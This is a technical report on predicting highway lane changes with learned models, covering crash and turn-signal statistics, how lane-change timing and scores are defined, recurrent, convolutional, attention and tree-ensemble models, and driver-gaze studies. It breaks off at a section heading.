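# Predicting drivers' lane changes and crash risk on highways with learned models, and what it would take to validate the predictions for safety

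## Lane changes, drivers' intentions and how predictions are scored

Lane-change prediction means estimating, a few seconds ahead, whether a vehicle will move into an adjacent lane. Engineers train statistical models on recordings of driving, usually to classify the upcoming maneuver as a left lane change, a right lane change or lane keeping. Driver-assistance systems could use the prediction to warn a driver before an unsafe lane change begins, and automated vehicles could use it to make room for a cut-in, which is a lane change by another vehicle into the space ahead of them.

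Researchers often say they predict "lane-change intention", meaning the driver's decision to change lanes. Because nobody can observe a decision, each study measures something else in its place, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing published results.

### Crashes and turn signals

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, classifies vehicles in crashes by what each was doing just before the crash. Its *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* lists 556,309 vehicles that were merging or changing lanes. They made up 5.7% of all vehicles in one- and two-vehicle crashes on all types of road, but only 3.1% of those in injury crashes and 1.7% of those in fatal crashes. About 85% of them were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 73% of vehicles overall.

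Lane changes account for a larger share of crashes than of vehicles, because a lane-change crash usually also involves a car that was staying in its lane. If each of the 556,309 vehicles had been in a separate crash, those crashes would make up about 9% of the 6.1 million that police reported in 2023. This figure is an upper limit, and it leaves out crashes with three or more vehicles.

Papers on prediction tend to quote older crash figures. *End-to-End Spatio-Temporal Attention-Based Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2023) cites 539,000 lane-change crashes in 1999, 9% of the total. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) uses 2004 data, in which lane-change crashes made up 7.62% of two-vehicle crashes between light vehicles. These percentages do not show a trend, because they have different denominators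 and NHTSA replaced its sampling system in 2016.

Turn signals are an unreliable guide to lane changes because drivers often signal late or not at all. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Turn Signal Usage Patterns in Lane Changes*, examined 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden. Drivers signalled before starting the manoeuvre in 59.9% of cases, only after starting it in 32.9%, and never in 7.2%. Rates elsewhere vary widely, partly depending on whether drivers are being observed. Among the earlier studies that Jokhio and colleagues review, drivers in Ohio signalled 92% of the time with an observer in the car, while 16 drivers in Virginia without one signalled 44% of the time. Drivers on a Chinese highway signalled in only about 65% of changes even after researchers had told them to.

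Signal use also depends on whether the driver planned the lane change. In a study of commuters around Washington, DC, NHTSA looked at 135 lane changes that ended in a crash or a near-crash. Drivers signalled 85% of their planned changes to the left, but only 24% of the unplanned ones, in which they swerved left to avoid a crash ahead. A system that relies on the turn signal will miss most of those swerves.

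### One lane change at four moments

A driver catching up with a slow truck checks the mirror. Some seconds later the driver signals or turns the wheel, and the car begins to drift sideways. The car then crosses the lane line and finally settles in the new lane. Researchers can time each of these four moments, with varying success.

The first mirror check is the closest observable sign of a driver's decision to change lanes. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008), an analysis of vehicle tracks, calls the decision "impossible to measure". Only a camera inside the car can record the glance, and drivers do not always look. In the Washington crashes and near-crashes, 46% of drivers looked towards the left mirror, and 50% towards the left window, in the three seconds before a planned change to the left.

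**The start of the manoeuvre** depends on which rule researchers choose. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) dates it from the point where the vehicle is at least 0.2 m from the lane centre and then keeps moving the same way for at least half a second. The distance condition alone would also pick up ordinary drift, because drivers in the Swedish data who were not changing lanes routinely strayed up to about 0.4 m from the centre. Jokhio and colleagues used sideways speed instead and tried five thresholds between 0.10 and 0.30 m/s. With thresholds of 0.20 m/s and above, video checks showed that some cars had already crossed the line by their supposed start. They settled on 0.15 m/s, and added cars that crept to within 5 cm of the line without reaching that speed. Their finding that a third of drivers signal late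 therefore depends partly on this choice, since a later "start" would turn some late signals into early ones.

**The moment of crossing the line** is easier to identify. *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) measures the time remaining until the centre of the vehicle crosses the lane marking, an event that a camera on a drone or a building can record.

Under the rule Shi and colleagues use, a lane change ends when the whole vehicle is inside the new lane and does not drift back during the next second.

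A prediction horizon is the time between the prediction and one of these moments, and it is hard to interpret unless the paper says which one. Suppose a car starts to drift two seconds before it crosses the line. A model that predicts the lane change 2.5 s before the crossing is 0.5 s ahead of the first visible movement, while one that predicts it 2.5 s before the drift starts is 4.5 s ahead of the crossing. An abstract could describe either prediction as "2.5 seconds in advance". Zhao and colleagues note that studies disagree about where a lane change starts and finishes, and conclude that the studies' lead times are not comparable.

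The same problem arises when people make the predictions. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), volunteers watched traffic recorded around Madrid and pressed a button when they thought a car was beginning to change lanes. The researchers measured how long after the start of the manoeuvre each press came and how long before its middle, so a press between those two points was late by the first measure and early by the second.

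Some papers use "horizon" to mean a time window rather than a lead time. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predict at every video frame whether a lane change will occur within the next *h* seconds, with *h* ranging from one to six. A six-second result therefore includes frames just before a lane change as well as frames six seconds before it, which makes the test easier than predicting every change six seconds ahead.

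A model's score also depends on the rule for counting a prediction as correct. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* (2020) criticises a lenient rule from earlier work, under which any positive prediction counts as correct if a lane change follows within eight seconds. A model that keeps switching between "change" and "no change" can score well under that rule. The paper's stricter rule requires every prediction to be positive over a set period leading right up to the lane change.

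### The car's own driver and everybody else

Lane-change prediction can mean either predicting what a car's own driver will do or predicting the next move of another vehicle, called the target vehicle, which the car can observe only from outside.

A car can film its own driver's face and body and read the steering angle directly. Zhao and colleagues built a model that uses video of the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead, together with speed and steering angle, to give earlier warnings. They argue that existing systems react to the vehicle's movement or to visible actions such as signalling and steering, which can leave the driver too little time. Such a model can also be used in shared control, where driver and car both steer. If it predicts that the driver will move left, the car can resist that steering less.

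Less evidence is available about a target vehicle. The fullest set of inputs that Kılınç and colleagues consider has 28 entries for each moment: the vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road, and, for each of eight neighbouring positions, whether a vehicle is present, the gap to it and its relative speed. The set includes no turn signal and nothing about the driver, such as mirror checks. A closing gap to a slow truck may still hint at a lane change before the car moves sideways.

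Results that depend on gaze therefore do not carry over to other vehicles. Zhao and colleagues compare a lead time of 3.5 s, from an earlier study with a camera in the cabin, with 1.1 s for a method that uses trajectories. The shorter figure comes from a study of surrounding vehicles, whose drivers a cabin camera could not have filmed, and that study also used its own definition of when a lane change starts. The gap is partly due to the different tasks and partly due to the different definitions, so it does not show how early an automated vehicle could predict a cut-in.

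Inconsistent use of the term "ego vehicle" adds to the confusion. In *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems*, it means the automated car that makes the prediction. Shi and colleagues use it for the vehicle whose lane change they predict, although their data show that vehicle from above and they know nothing about its driver. This report uses "target vehicle" for the vehicle whose lane change is predicted.

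Automated vehicles use predictions about target vehicles in their planning. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) compares a vehicle that only reacts to a merging car with one that acts on a prediction made about 2.5 s before the car crosses the line. The reacting vehicle braked 0.97 s before the collision and hit the other car. With the prediction, the vehicle began braking about 3.5 s before the time of that collision and avoided it. This is one selected scenario in which the prediction was right, so it shows how the extra time can help but not how often a vehicle would have it. A planner also has to weigh uncertain predictions, so it needs good calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) as well as the predicted direction. Even a correct prediction doesn't establish whether the lane change is dangerous. Researchers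 assess that with other quantities, such as time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed.

### What the scores measure

A model that predicts a left change, a right change or neither can be wrong in six ways, which a confusion table shows separately. The table below covers 1,000 invented moments of driving, of which 50 came before a left change, 50 before a right change and 900 before neither.

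| What the driver did | Predicted left | Predicted right | Predicted keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed left | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Changed right | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Kept the lane | 10 | 30 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 60 | 890 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, here (40 + 30 + 860) / 1,000, or 93%. A model that always predicts lane keeping would miss every lane change and still be 90% accurate, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model can predict lane changes.

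Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happen, and recall is the share of actual changes that the model predicts. For right changes, precision is 30/60, or 50%, and recall is 30/50, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 is 0.55 for right changes, 0.80 for left changes, where precision and recall are both 80%, and 0.96 for lane keeping. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, a model cannot get a high F1 by predicting a change all the time, which would raise recall but make precision very low.

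Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, which is 0.77 here. It weights each class equally, however rare, so the weak result on right changes pulls the score well below the 93% accuracy. The model that always predicts lane keeping scores only 0.32.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because it is calculated from precision, which depends on how much lane keeping the test set contains. If the 900 lane-keeping moments were cut to 50 and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision on right changes would rise from 50% to about 95%. Researchers do build test sets with much less lane keeping than real driving. The trips that Zhao and colleagues drew on had about six high-speed lane changes per half hour, but their data set has 548 lane changes and only 274 stretches without one. A score from such a set is a poor guide to the number of false alarms per hour on the road.

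A paper's definition of a metric can also differ from the usual one. The "accuracy" that *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* reports for its run-time test is recall, the number of correctly predicted lane changes divided by the number of real ones, so it does not account for false alarms.

### Labels that come from the future

Models learn to predict intention from examples labeled by what the driver did next. Shi and colleagues give the model only the record up to a given moment and use the seconds after it to assign the label. Kılınç and colleagues write of a driver's "true intention" at each frame, but define it by whether a lane change occurs within the next *h* seconds. A driver who will change lanes in four seconds is therefore labeled as intending to keep the lane if *h* is three and to change lanes if *h* is five, even though the driver's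 thoughts are the same.

This scheme doesn't record lane changes that a driver wanted to make but abandoned. Suppose the driver behind the truck checks the mirror, sees a fast car approaching and stays in the lane. The scheme labels this as lane keeping. If a model detects the driver's intention and predicts a lane change, the prediction counts as a false alarm, and training teaches the model to ignore the same signs. Zhao and colleagues took their lane-keeping examples from stretches some distance from any completed lane change, but those stretches may still contain abandoned lane changes.

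How much this matters depends on the use. An automated vehicle planning around another vehicle mainly needs to predict where that vehicle will be, so a label based on the manoeuvre works fairly well, although an abandoned lane change can still begin with a sudden move towards the line. The problem is more serious for a system that warns its own driver. The warning is meant for a driver who wants to pull out but has not yet seen a fast car in the next lane. If that driver notices the car in time and stays in lane, the data show only lane keeping.

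## How recurrent, convolutional and ensemble models make the prediction

A lane-change model uses the last few seconds of driving data to estimate the probabilities of a left change, a right change and lane keeping. A recurrent network processes the data frame by frame, carrying information forward from earlier frames, while a convolutional network slides small filters over the frames. Decision trees don't account for the order of the frames, so researchers usually summarise the data as a fixed set of numbers first.

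### From recorded signals to three probabilities

In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) gave three kinds of network the same input, taken from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways at 25 frames a second. Each frame has four numbers (position and speed, along and across the road) for the target vehicle and for each of up to eight neighbours, so three seconds of driving become a matrix with 75 rows and 36 columns. Traffic on the two carriageways moves in opposite directions across the image, so the researchers flipped the signs where necessary to make a move to the left look the same on both.

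A model of a car's own driver can also take head and gaze angles as inputs. An angle alone doesn't show what the driver was looking at, since a mirror and a car in the next lane can lie in nearly the same direction. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses one camera facing the driver and another facing the road to identify the object or region the driver is looking at in each frame. Gaze tracking can also drop out when the driver turns away from the road ahead, as in a shoulder check. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) fills such gaps with forecasts rather than observations of the driver's gaze.

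The model still needs input values where there is no neighbouring vehicle, so Kılınç and colleagues enter a gap of 250 m and a speed difference of zero. They can also add a flag that distinguishes an empty position from one whose vehicle is far away. If a sensor stops detecting a real vehicle and the software fills in these defaults, an occupied lane looks free. Repeating the last known values worked better in their tests.

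At the other end, the model computes a score *s* for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(left) = exp(s_left) / [exp(s_left) + exp(s_right) + exp(s_keep)]

A softmax function converts scores of 2 for changing left, 1 for keeping the lane and 0 for changing right into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the maneuver that the rest of the recording shows the driver made. Some models have a second output that estimates collision risk.

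### How an LSTM retains a glance

At each frame, a plain recurrent network computes a new internal state from the current frame and the previous state. During training, the error signal passes back through every frame, and over a long sequence it tends to shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The network then learns little from early events, such as a mirror check several seconds before the lane change.

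Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. It adds a separate memory, the cell state *c*, and gates control what enters, stays in and leaves it. In the equations below, xₜ is the current frame and hₜ₋₁ is the network's output at the previous frame.

| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) |
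| Candidate value | gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) |
| New cell state | cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ |
| New output | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) |

Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The products in the last two rows are element by element, so each memory cell has its own gate values.

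Suppose a driver glances at the left mirror. The candidate value encodes the glance, and an input gate near 1 writes it into a cell. In each later frame, the forget gate multiplies the stored value, preserving it if the gate is near 1 and erasing it if the gate is near 0. The output gate controls how much the stored value affects the current prediction. It could stay near 0 until a gap opens in the left lane and then rise, so that the prediction reflects both the glance and the gap. This example is simplified, since the values stored in a trained network's cells seldom have such a clear meaning.

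The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate, so it always multiplied the old cell state by 1. On long inputs, the stored value could grow until the cell no longer worked as a memory. Later researchers added the gate so that the network could clear a cell. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that the gate's value starts close to 1, which keeps the cell from losing its contents early in training.

At video frame rates, small differences in the forget gate greatly change how much the cell retains. If the gate stays constant at *f* and nothing new enters the cell, a fraction *f* to the power *k* remains after *k* frames. After three seconds at 25 frames a second, or 75 frames, a gate of 0.98 keeps 22% of the mirror glance, a gate of 0.995 keeps 69%, and a gate of 0.9 keeps less than 0.1%. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) gives the rule that a gate of 1 − 1/T has a forgetting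 time of about T steps, after which about 37% is left. That is 50 frames (two seconds) for 0.98 and 200 frames (eight seconds) for 0.995.

An untrained LSTM usually starts far from those values. *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026) measured how strongly a network's output depended on earlier inputs in artificial memory tasks. Before training, this dependence fell by about 17% per step in a conventional LSTM. At 25 frames a second, about 1% of it would remain after one second. Training can slow the decay, but it has to start from a very weak signal.

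Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, proposed initializing the forget gates so that their forgetting times range up to a chosen maximum. In the memory tasks, this cut the average loss to about 4% per step. The drawback, according to *Slower is Better* (2021), is that the researcher must know the longest relevant delay in advance. That is easy for a lane-change model, because the delay can't exceed the length of the window. With a 75-frame window, the slowest gates would start at 74/75, or about 0.987.

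A lower frame rate also helps. At five frames a second, a glance three seconds ago is only 15 steps back, and a gate of 0.98 keeps 74% of it. But a gate cannot recover anything outside the input window. Zhao and colleagues used windows of 1 to 1.5 seconds, so a mirror check three seconds before the prediction was not in the input.

### Reading the window in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) joins the outputs of two LSTMs, one that reads the window of frames from oldest to newest and one that reads it from newest to oldest. Both read only the frames in the window, so reading backward doesn't give the model any data from after the window ends.

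A Bi-LSTM can legitimately read a window of frames both forwards and backwards as long as the window ends at the moment of prediction, because every frame has already been recorded by then. Shi and colleagues follow this rule with their Bi-LSTM. If the window ran even half a second past that moment, it could include the start of the lane change the model is meant to predict. Future information can also leak in earlier in the processing, if software smooths each position using later frames.

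The backward pass is better suited to early cues, such as a glance at the start of the window, because it processes the oldest frame last. The forward pass can lose that information over 75 frames. The backward pass takes more computation, however, because it has to reprocess the whole window each time a new frame arrives, while a forward LSTM can just update its memory with that frame.

### Filters over images, traffic grids and time

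A convolutional network applies small sets of weights, called filters, at every position of its input. At each position it multiplies a filter's weights by the input values there and adds up the results. Each filter produces a map of where a pattern occurs, and further layers apply filters to those maps. In a camera image, the first filters typically respond to edges, and later ones to larger shapes such as the outline of a turned head.

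Zhao and colleagues feed the output of a convolutional network into a recurrent one. At each time step they shrink the images of face, body and road to 256 by 256 pixels each, or roughly 590,000 colour values in total. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, condenses each image to 512 numbers, which makes 1,536 for the three views. These go, step by step, into a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates instead of three. Its final state of 512 numbers passes through a few ordinary layers to give the three class scores. The convolutional network thus picks out where the head is turned in each frame, and the recurrent unit tracks how that changes.

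An image network's accuracy also depends on how it receives the driver's gaze. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) compared several ways of supplying gaze when predicting a range of manoeuvres. Accuracy was 68.1% without gaze and 71.6% with the gaze marked on the image. Adding a separate crop of the area the driver was looking at raised it to 74.6% at the best crop size. The smallest crops gave no improvement, perhaps because they cut out too much of the scene around the point of gaze.

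For a target vehicle, the image can be a map of the traffic instead. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) cites work from 2017 that applied a convolutional network to simplified bird's-eye views. In the simplest version, software divides the road around the vehicle into cells and marks the occupied ones. A filter covering two lanes can respond to a vehicle ahead with free space to its left, anywhere on the grid. If the cells are 5 m long, a car closing at 2 m/s can stay in the same cell for 2.5 seconds, so the network also needs either the vehicles' speeds or a very fine grid.

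In *Inferring the Driver's Lane Change Intention through LiDAR-Based Environment Analysis*, a study of city driving, Díaz-Álvarez, Clavijo and colleagues (2021) turned distances measured by a rooftop laser scanner into a panoramic image of the car's surroundings, 360 pixels wide and 6 high. The view straight ahead was split between the two ends of the image, so they copied a strip from each end onto the other so that the convolutional filters could process it whole. Speed and other single values entered the network after the convolutional layers because they could not be placed in the panorama. Because the network had no memory, the input also included the situation one and two seconds earlier.

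Filters can also slide along time. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the position two frames ago from the current one. If a car's sideways position over five frames is 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 cm, the filter gives 1, 3 and 5 cm, which shows that the car is drifting faster. De Cristofaro and colleagues used filters that cover three or five frames but only one column at a time. Adjacent columns in their matrix, such as one car's speed and another's distance, have no natural order, so any pattern a filter detected across them would depend on an arbitrary arrangement.

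### Attention

An attention layer compares every frame with every other frame directly. From each frame it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one frame's query and another's key determines how much of the second frame's value goes into the result:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here *d* is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. When the car starts to drift, the model can use a mirror check from 70 frames earlier as easily as the previous frame, because the information doesn't decay over the intervening frames. The comparison ignores order, so the model adds a code for each frame's position in the window. A Transformer is a network built mainly from such attention layers.

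The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the input length, so a window of 75 frames requires 5,625. Zhao and colleagues apply attention to 64 image regions in each of three views over 15 frames, which makes 2,880 items and about 8.3 million comparisons per attention operation. They cite this, and the amount of training data a larger network would need, as reasons for keeping the window short.

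Comparisons between network types can also depend on the networks' sizes. De Cristofaro and colleagues found that Transformers did best overall, but they list a width of 128 for their best Transformer and widths of one or two for their LSTM layers. An LSTM that narrow is a weak baseline because it has to compress three seconds of traffic into one or two numbers.

### Features built from physics

A network that receives raw positions has to learn that a shrinking gap matters. Researchers can instead calculate such quantities in advance. Shi and colleagues start with familiar measures such as time to collision, distance to the vehicle ahead and the size of the gap in the next lane, and describe how each changes over the window. Their basic tool is the slope of a straight line fitted to the recent values, which they use to estimate how soon a measure will cross a danger threshold if the trend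 continues.

One of their features compares the time available with the time needed:

feasibility margin = expected lifetime of the gap − time to complete the lane change

If a 40 m gap in the left lane is shrinking by 5 m/s and a driver needs at least 20 m, the gap will stay large enough for four seconds. If the lane change takes five seconds, the margin is −1 second, and a left change is unlikely even if the car has drifted slightly to the left. If the gap were shrinking by only 2.5 m/s, the margin would be +3 seconds. Other features estimate whether changing lanes would reduce the risk from nearby vehicles, and whether the car's sideways motion, its heading and the available gap all indicate a move in the same direction. Another group counts reversals, such as a drift towards the line followed by a return, which can help identify lane changes that a driver begins and abandons.

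Such formulas reflect their designers' assumptions. The "interaction pressure" from a neighbouring vehicle rises with the size of the speed difference, regardless of its direction, and falls with distance. A car dropping back therefore adds as much pressure as one closing in at the same rate, and the model needs other features to tell them apart.

On drone recordings, tree models using physical features scored higher than a Bi-LSTM and a Transformer that Shi and colleagues trained on raw tracks. Their full model joins the Bi-LSTM's output to the physical features and passes both to a set of decision trees.

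*DNC-IMM* (Byun, 2026) keeps more of the physics in the model. It builds on an interacting multiple model, a standard tracking method that runs several motion models in parallel and shifts probability towards those that best fit the measurements. A neural network adjusts the chance of switching between motion models and the weight given to each measurement, based on the surrounding traffic. The prediction still comes from the tracking method's probabilities, which makes it easier to trace than a prediction made directly by a network.

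### Boosting, bagging and stacking

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the sideways speed exceeds 0.2 m/s, and outputs a number. One small tree is a crude predictor, so gradient boosting builds many in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. For a left change, the first tree might contribute +0.8 because the car is drifting left, the second +0.5 because it is catching up with a truck, and the third −0.4 because another car is alongside, for a score of 0.9. Kılınç and colleagues compute a separate sum for each of the three classes and turn the sums into probabilities with softmax.

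Boosted trees handle a mix of speeds, distances and flags well, but they don't carry information over from earlier frames. Researchers can include trends in the input, as Shi and colleagues do, or combine many frames into one long input. Kılınç and colleagues test the long input with 10 and 40 frames. They also pass single-frame predictions through a Bayesian filter, which combines them over time.

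Bagging trains several models separately, each on a random sample of the training data, and then averages their probabilities or takes a vote. The samples are usually drawn with replacement, so each leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others. Researchers have similarly trained ensembles of LSTMs on varied samples to predict lane changes from drivers' head and eye movements.

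Stacking uses another model to combine the predictions. This model might learn to give more weight to an LSTM when the driver's face is clearly visible and to boosted trees when it is not. It should be trained on the first models' predictions for data they were not trained on, because otherwise it will favour whichever model has memorised the most. "Stacked" also has other meanings in this field. The "stacked" trees of Kılınç and colleagues take stacked frames as input, and a "stacked" LSTM has several layers.

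### What a majority vote can gain

Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the models always make the same errors, the vote is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single model.

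In real ensembles, the models usually share some of their errors. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time. If all three are wrong in the same 5% of moments and their other errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 94.2% of the time. Most of the remaining errors are the shared ones, and adding more models of the same kind won't remove them.

Models trained on the same few drivers are likely to share many errors. Each random sample contains different stretches of driving, but nearly always from the same people. If all of those people turn their heads to check the mirror, every model in the ensemble can learn that a lane change follows a head turn. All of them will then make wrong predictions for a new driver who moves only the eyes. The models also share a camera, labels and often input features, so even using different network designs may not make their errors independent.

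Testing on the drivers used for training can hide this problem, because the errors that remain are more likely to come from quirks of each model's random sample, and voting reduces those errors. Researchers can check for the problem by counting how often the models are wrong together on drivers that none of them was trained on. Recording more drivers would probably help more than adding models.

### Training on rare lane changes

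Most of a recording is lane keeping, so a model trained on it can learn to predict little else. The most direct remedy is to discard some of the lane keeping. De Cristofaro and colleagues kept only as many lane-keeping examples as there were lane changes. With three-second windows and predictions up to three seconds ahead, this left 7,261 examples of lane keeping, 3,293 of left changes and 3,968 of right changes. They balanced the test data in the same way, so their precision figures don't apply to ordinary traffic.

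Another remedy keeps all the data but gives errors on rare classes more weight. With 900 moments of lane keeping and 50 before a left change, a weight of 18 on each left-change example would give the two classes equal influence. Shi and colleagues also use focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently. In its usual form, focal loss gives an example about 1/200 as much weight when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 95% as when it assigns 30%.

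Unequal penalties for different errors also change how the model chooses its answer. Suppose it assigns 80% to lane keeping, 15% to a left change and 5% to a right change, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed change or a wrong direction. Predicting lane keeping then has an expected penalty of 10 × 0.20, or 2.0, while predicting a left change has one of 0.80 + 10 × 0.05, or 1.3. The model therefore predicts a left change, although it assigns a much higher probability to lane keeping. This may suit a system that gently prepares the brakes, but it would irritate drivers if used to trigger warnings.

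Balancing the training data also distorts the probabilities. If a model is trained on 50% lane keeping and 25% each of left and right changes, but the shares on the road are 90%, 5% and 5%, its predictions will overstate lane changes. Suppose it gives one car a 60% probability of changing left, 35% of keeping its lane and 5% of changing right. These can be corrected by dividing each probability by the class's share of the training data, multiplying by its share on the road, and rescaling the results to add up to one. The probability of a left change then falls from 60% to 16%. A planner that used the uncorrected 60% would brake for many cars that were staying in their lane. Kılınç and colleagues do the division and use their Bayesian filter to add information about how often intentions change in the recordings.

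## Studies that watch the driver, in real cars and in simulators

A camera inside a car can film the driver turning towards a mirror before the car moves sideways. McCall, Wipf and colleagues (2005) added head motion to their lane-change model because the car's path alone did not show whether a driver meant to change lanes or was drifting. Much of the later evidence comes from three sets of recordings made on real roads.

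The most widely used dataset is Brain4Cars. Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2015), in *Car that Knows Before You Do*, put cameras, a GPS receiver and a speed logger in ten people's cars and asked them to drive as usual. The researchers collected 1,180 miles of city and freeway driving over two months.

A 2020 study recorded three drivers on the highway for about an hour each, covering 150 miles in all. *Ensemble deep learning-based lane-changing behavior prediction of manually driven vehicles* (Geng, Ma and Zhang, 2023) cites the study's main result, an average accuracy of 96.1% half a second before the lane change. Zhao and colleagues had many more drivers, because they took their examples from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that recorded people's driving for between a month and more than a year.

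| Recordings | Drivers | Lane changes | Lane-keeping examples | Lane changes per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (Brain4Cars) | 10 | 274 | 295 | 27 |
| Three-driver study, 2020 | 3 | 135 | 66 | 45 |
| Zhao and colleagues (MIT) | 83 | 548 | 274 | 7 |

### How early drivers start to look

In the three-driver study, drivers first checked a mirror an average of 6.1 seconds before starting the manoeuvre (median 5.4 seconds, range 1.8 to 22.4). The study counted the manoeuvre as starting when the driver signalled or, without a signal, first turned the wheel. The car reached the lane line another 1.9 seconds later on average, about eight seconds after the first mirror check.

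The researchers fitted a lognormal curve to the gaps between the first mirror check and the start of the lane change. If the gaps follow that curve, about 18% of first checks come less than 3.5 seconds before the start, so a model that has to predict 3.5 seconds ahead would have no mirror check to use in those lane changes.

Drivers also check their mirrors when they are staying in lane. In the three-driver study, those checks were much shorter and tended to cover both sides, while a driver preparing to change lanes looked at the same side several times. A model needs several seconds of data on the driver to detect that difference.

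The driver's gaze at a single moment gives a model much less information, as a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden shows. *A Machine-Learning Approach to Reduce the Risk of Collision When Changing Lanes* (Sun and Song, 2024) used road data from the driver-assistance company Zenseact, in which software had assigned each moment of the driver's gaze to one of ten zones. Drivers were looking ahead 71.8% of the time six seconds before a lane change and 65.4% of the time one second before it. The share for the driver-side mirror rose only from 15.6% to 17.3%, and the share for the passenger-side mirror from 1.3% to 3.8%.

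### What the driver's face adds to a view of the road

Jain and colleagues used hidden Markov models to compare inputs from inside and outside the car. Such a model represents the driver as passing through a series of unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain observations, such as a head turn. The researchers trained a separate model for each manoeuvre and chose the model that best explained the last few seconds of observations. The results for lane changes were as follows.

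| Inputs | Precision | Recall | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, speed and map | 75.0% | 60.4% | 3.5 s |
| Driver's face | 76.4% | 75.2% | 3.6 s |
| Both | 80.9% | 79.6% | 3.6 s |

The model found 15 more of every 100 lane changes when it used only the driver's face than when it used only the outside inputs, at about the same precision.

Zhao and colleagues got the same ranking from video. They trained their network on one camera view at a time, without speed or steering data, and tested it on the three seconds before a lane change. Accuracy was 72.7% with the view of the driver's face, 69.0% with the driver's body and 58.9% with the road ahead. The validation set held about 247 events, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly six points. The 3.7-point gap between the face and body views could therefore be chance, but the 13.8-point gap between the face and road views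 is too large for that.

Similarly, in the three-driver study, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed the head and gaze signals, but only slightly when they removed the information about lane markings.

All of these comparisons, however, compared the driver's face with only limited information about the road. Brain4Cars used six outside inputs: whether there was a lane on the left, whether there was one on the right, whether a junction or exit was within 15 metres, and the average, highest and lowest speed over the last five seconds. The three-driver study used the type of lane line on each side and the car's speed and heading. Neither set of inputs included other vehicles. The forward camera in the MIT cars could film a slow truck ahead, but not a car coming up from behind in the next lane. The results therefore do not show how much the driver's face would improve predictions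 that already use the gaps to neighbouring vehicles and their relative speeds, which are the standard inputs for predicting what a target vehicle will do.

Sun and Song described the car's own motion more fully, with 30 signals such as sideways speed and distance to the road edges. Adding the driver's gaze zone raised the F1 score for recognising an upcoming lane change from 0.709 to 0.712. It also cut the squared error in the predicted distance to the neighbouring lanes by 10%, from 0.438 to 0.394.

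This was a weak test of gaze. The data contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a model that always predicted a lane change would have scored 0.667. Results also varied from run to run. Elsewhere in the thesis, apparently the same model without gaze had a distance error of 0.354, lower than that of the version with gaze. The input also covered only the last second, which excludes most of the mirror checks drivers make while preparing to change lanes.

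### Accuracy several seconds ahead

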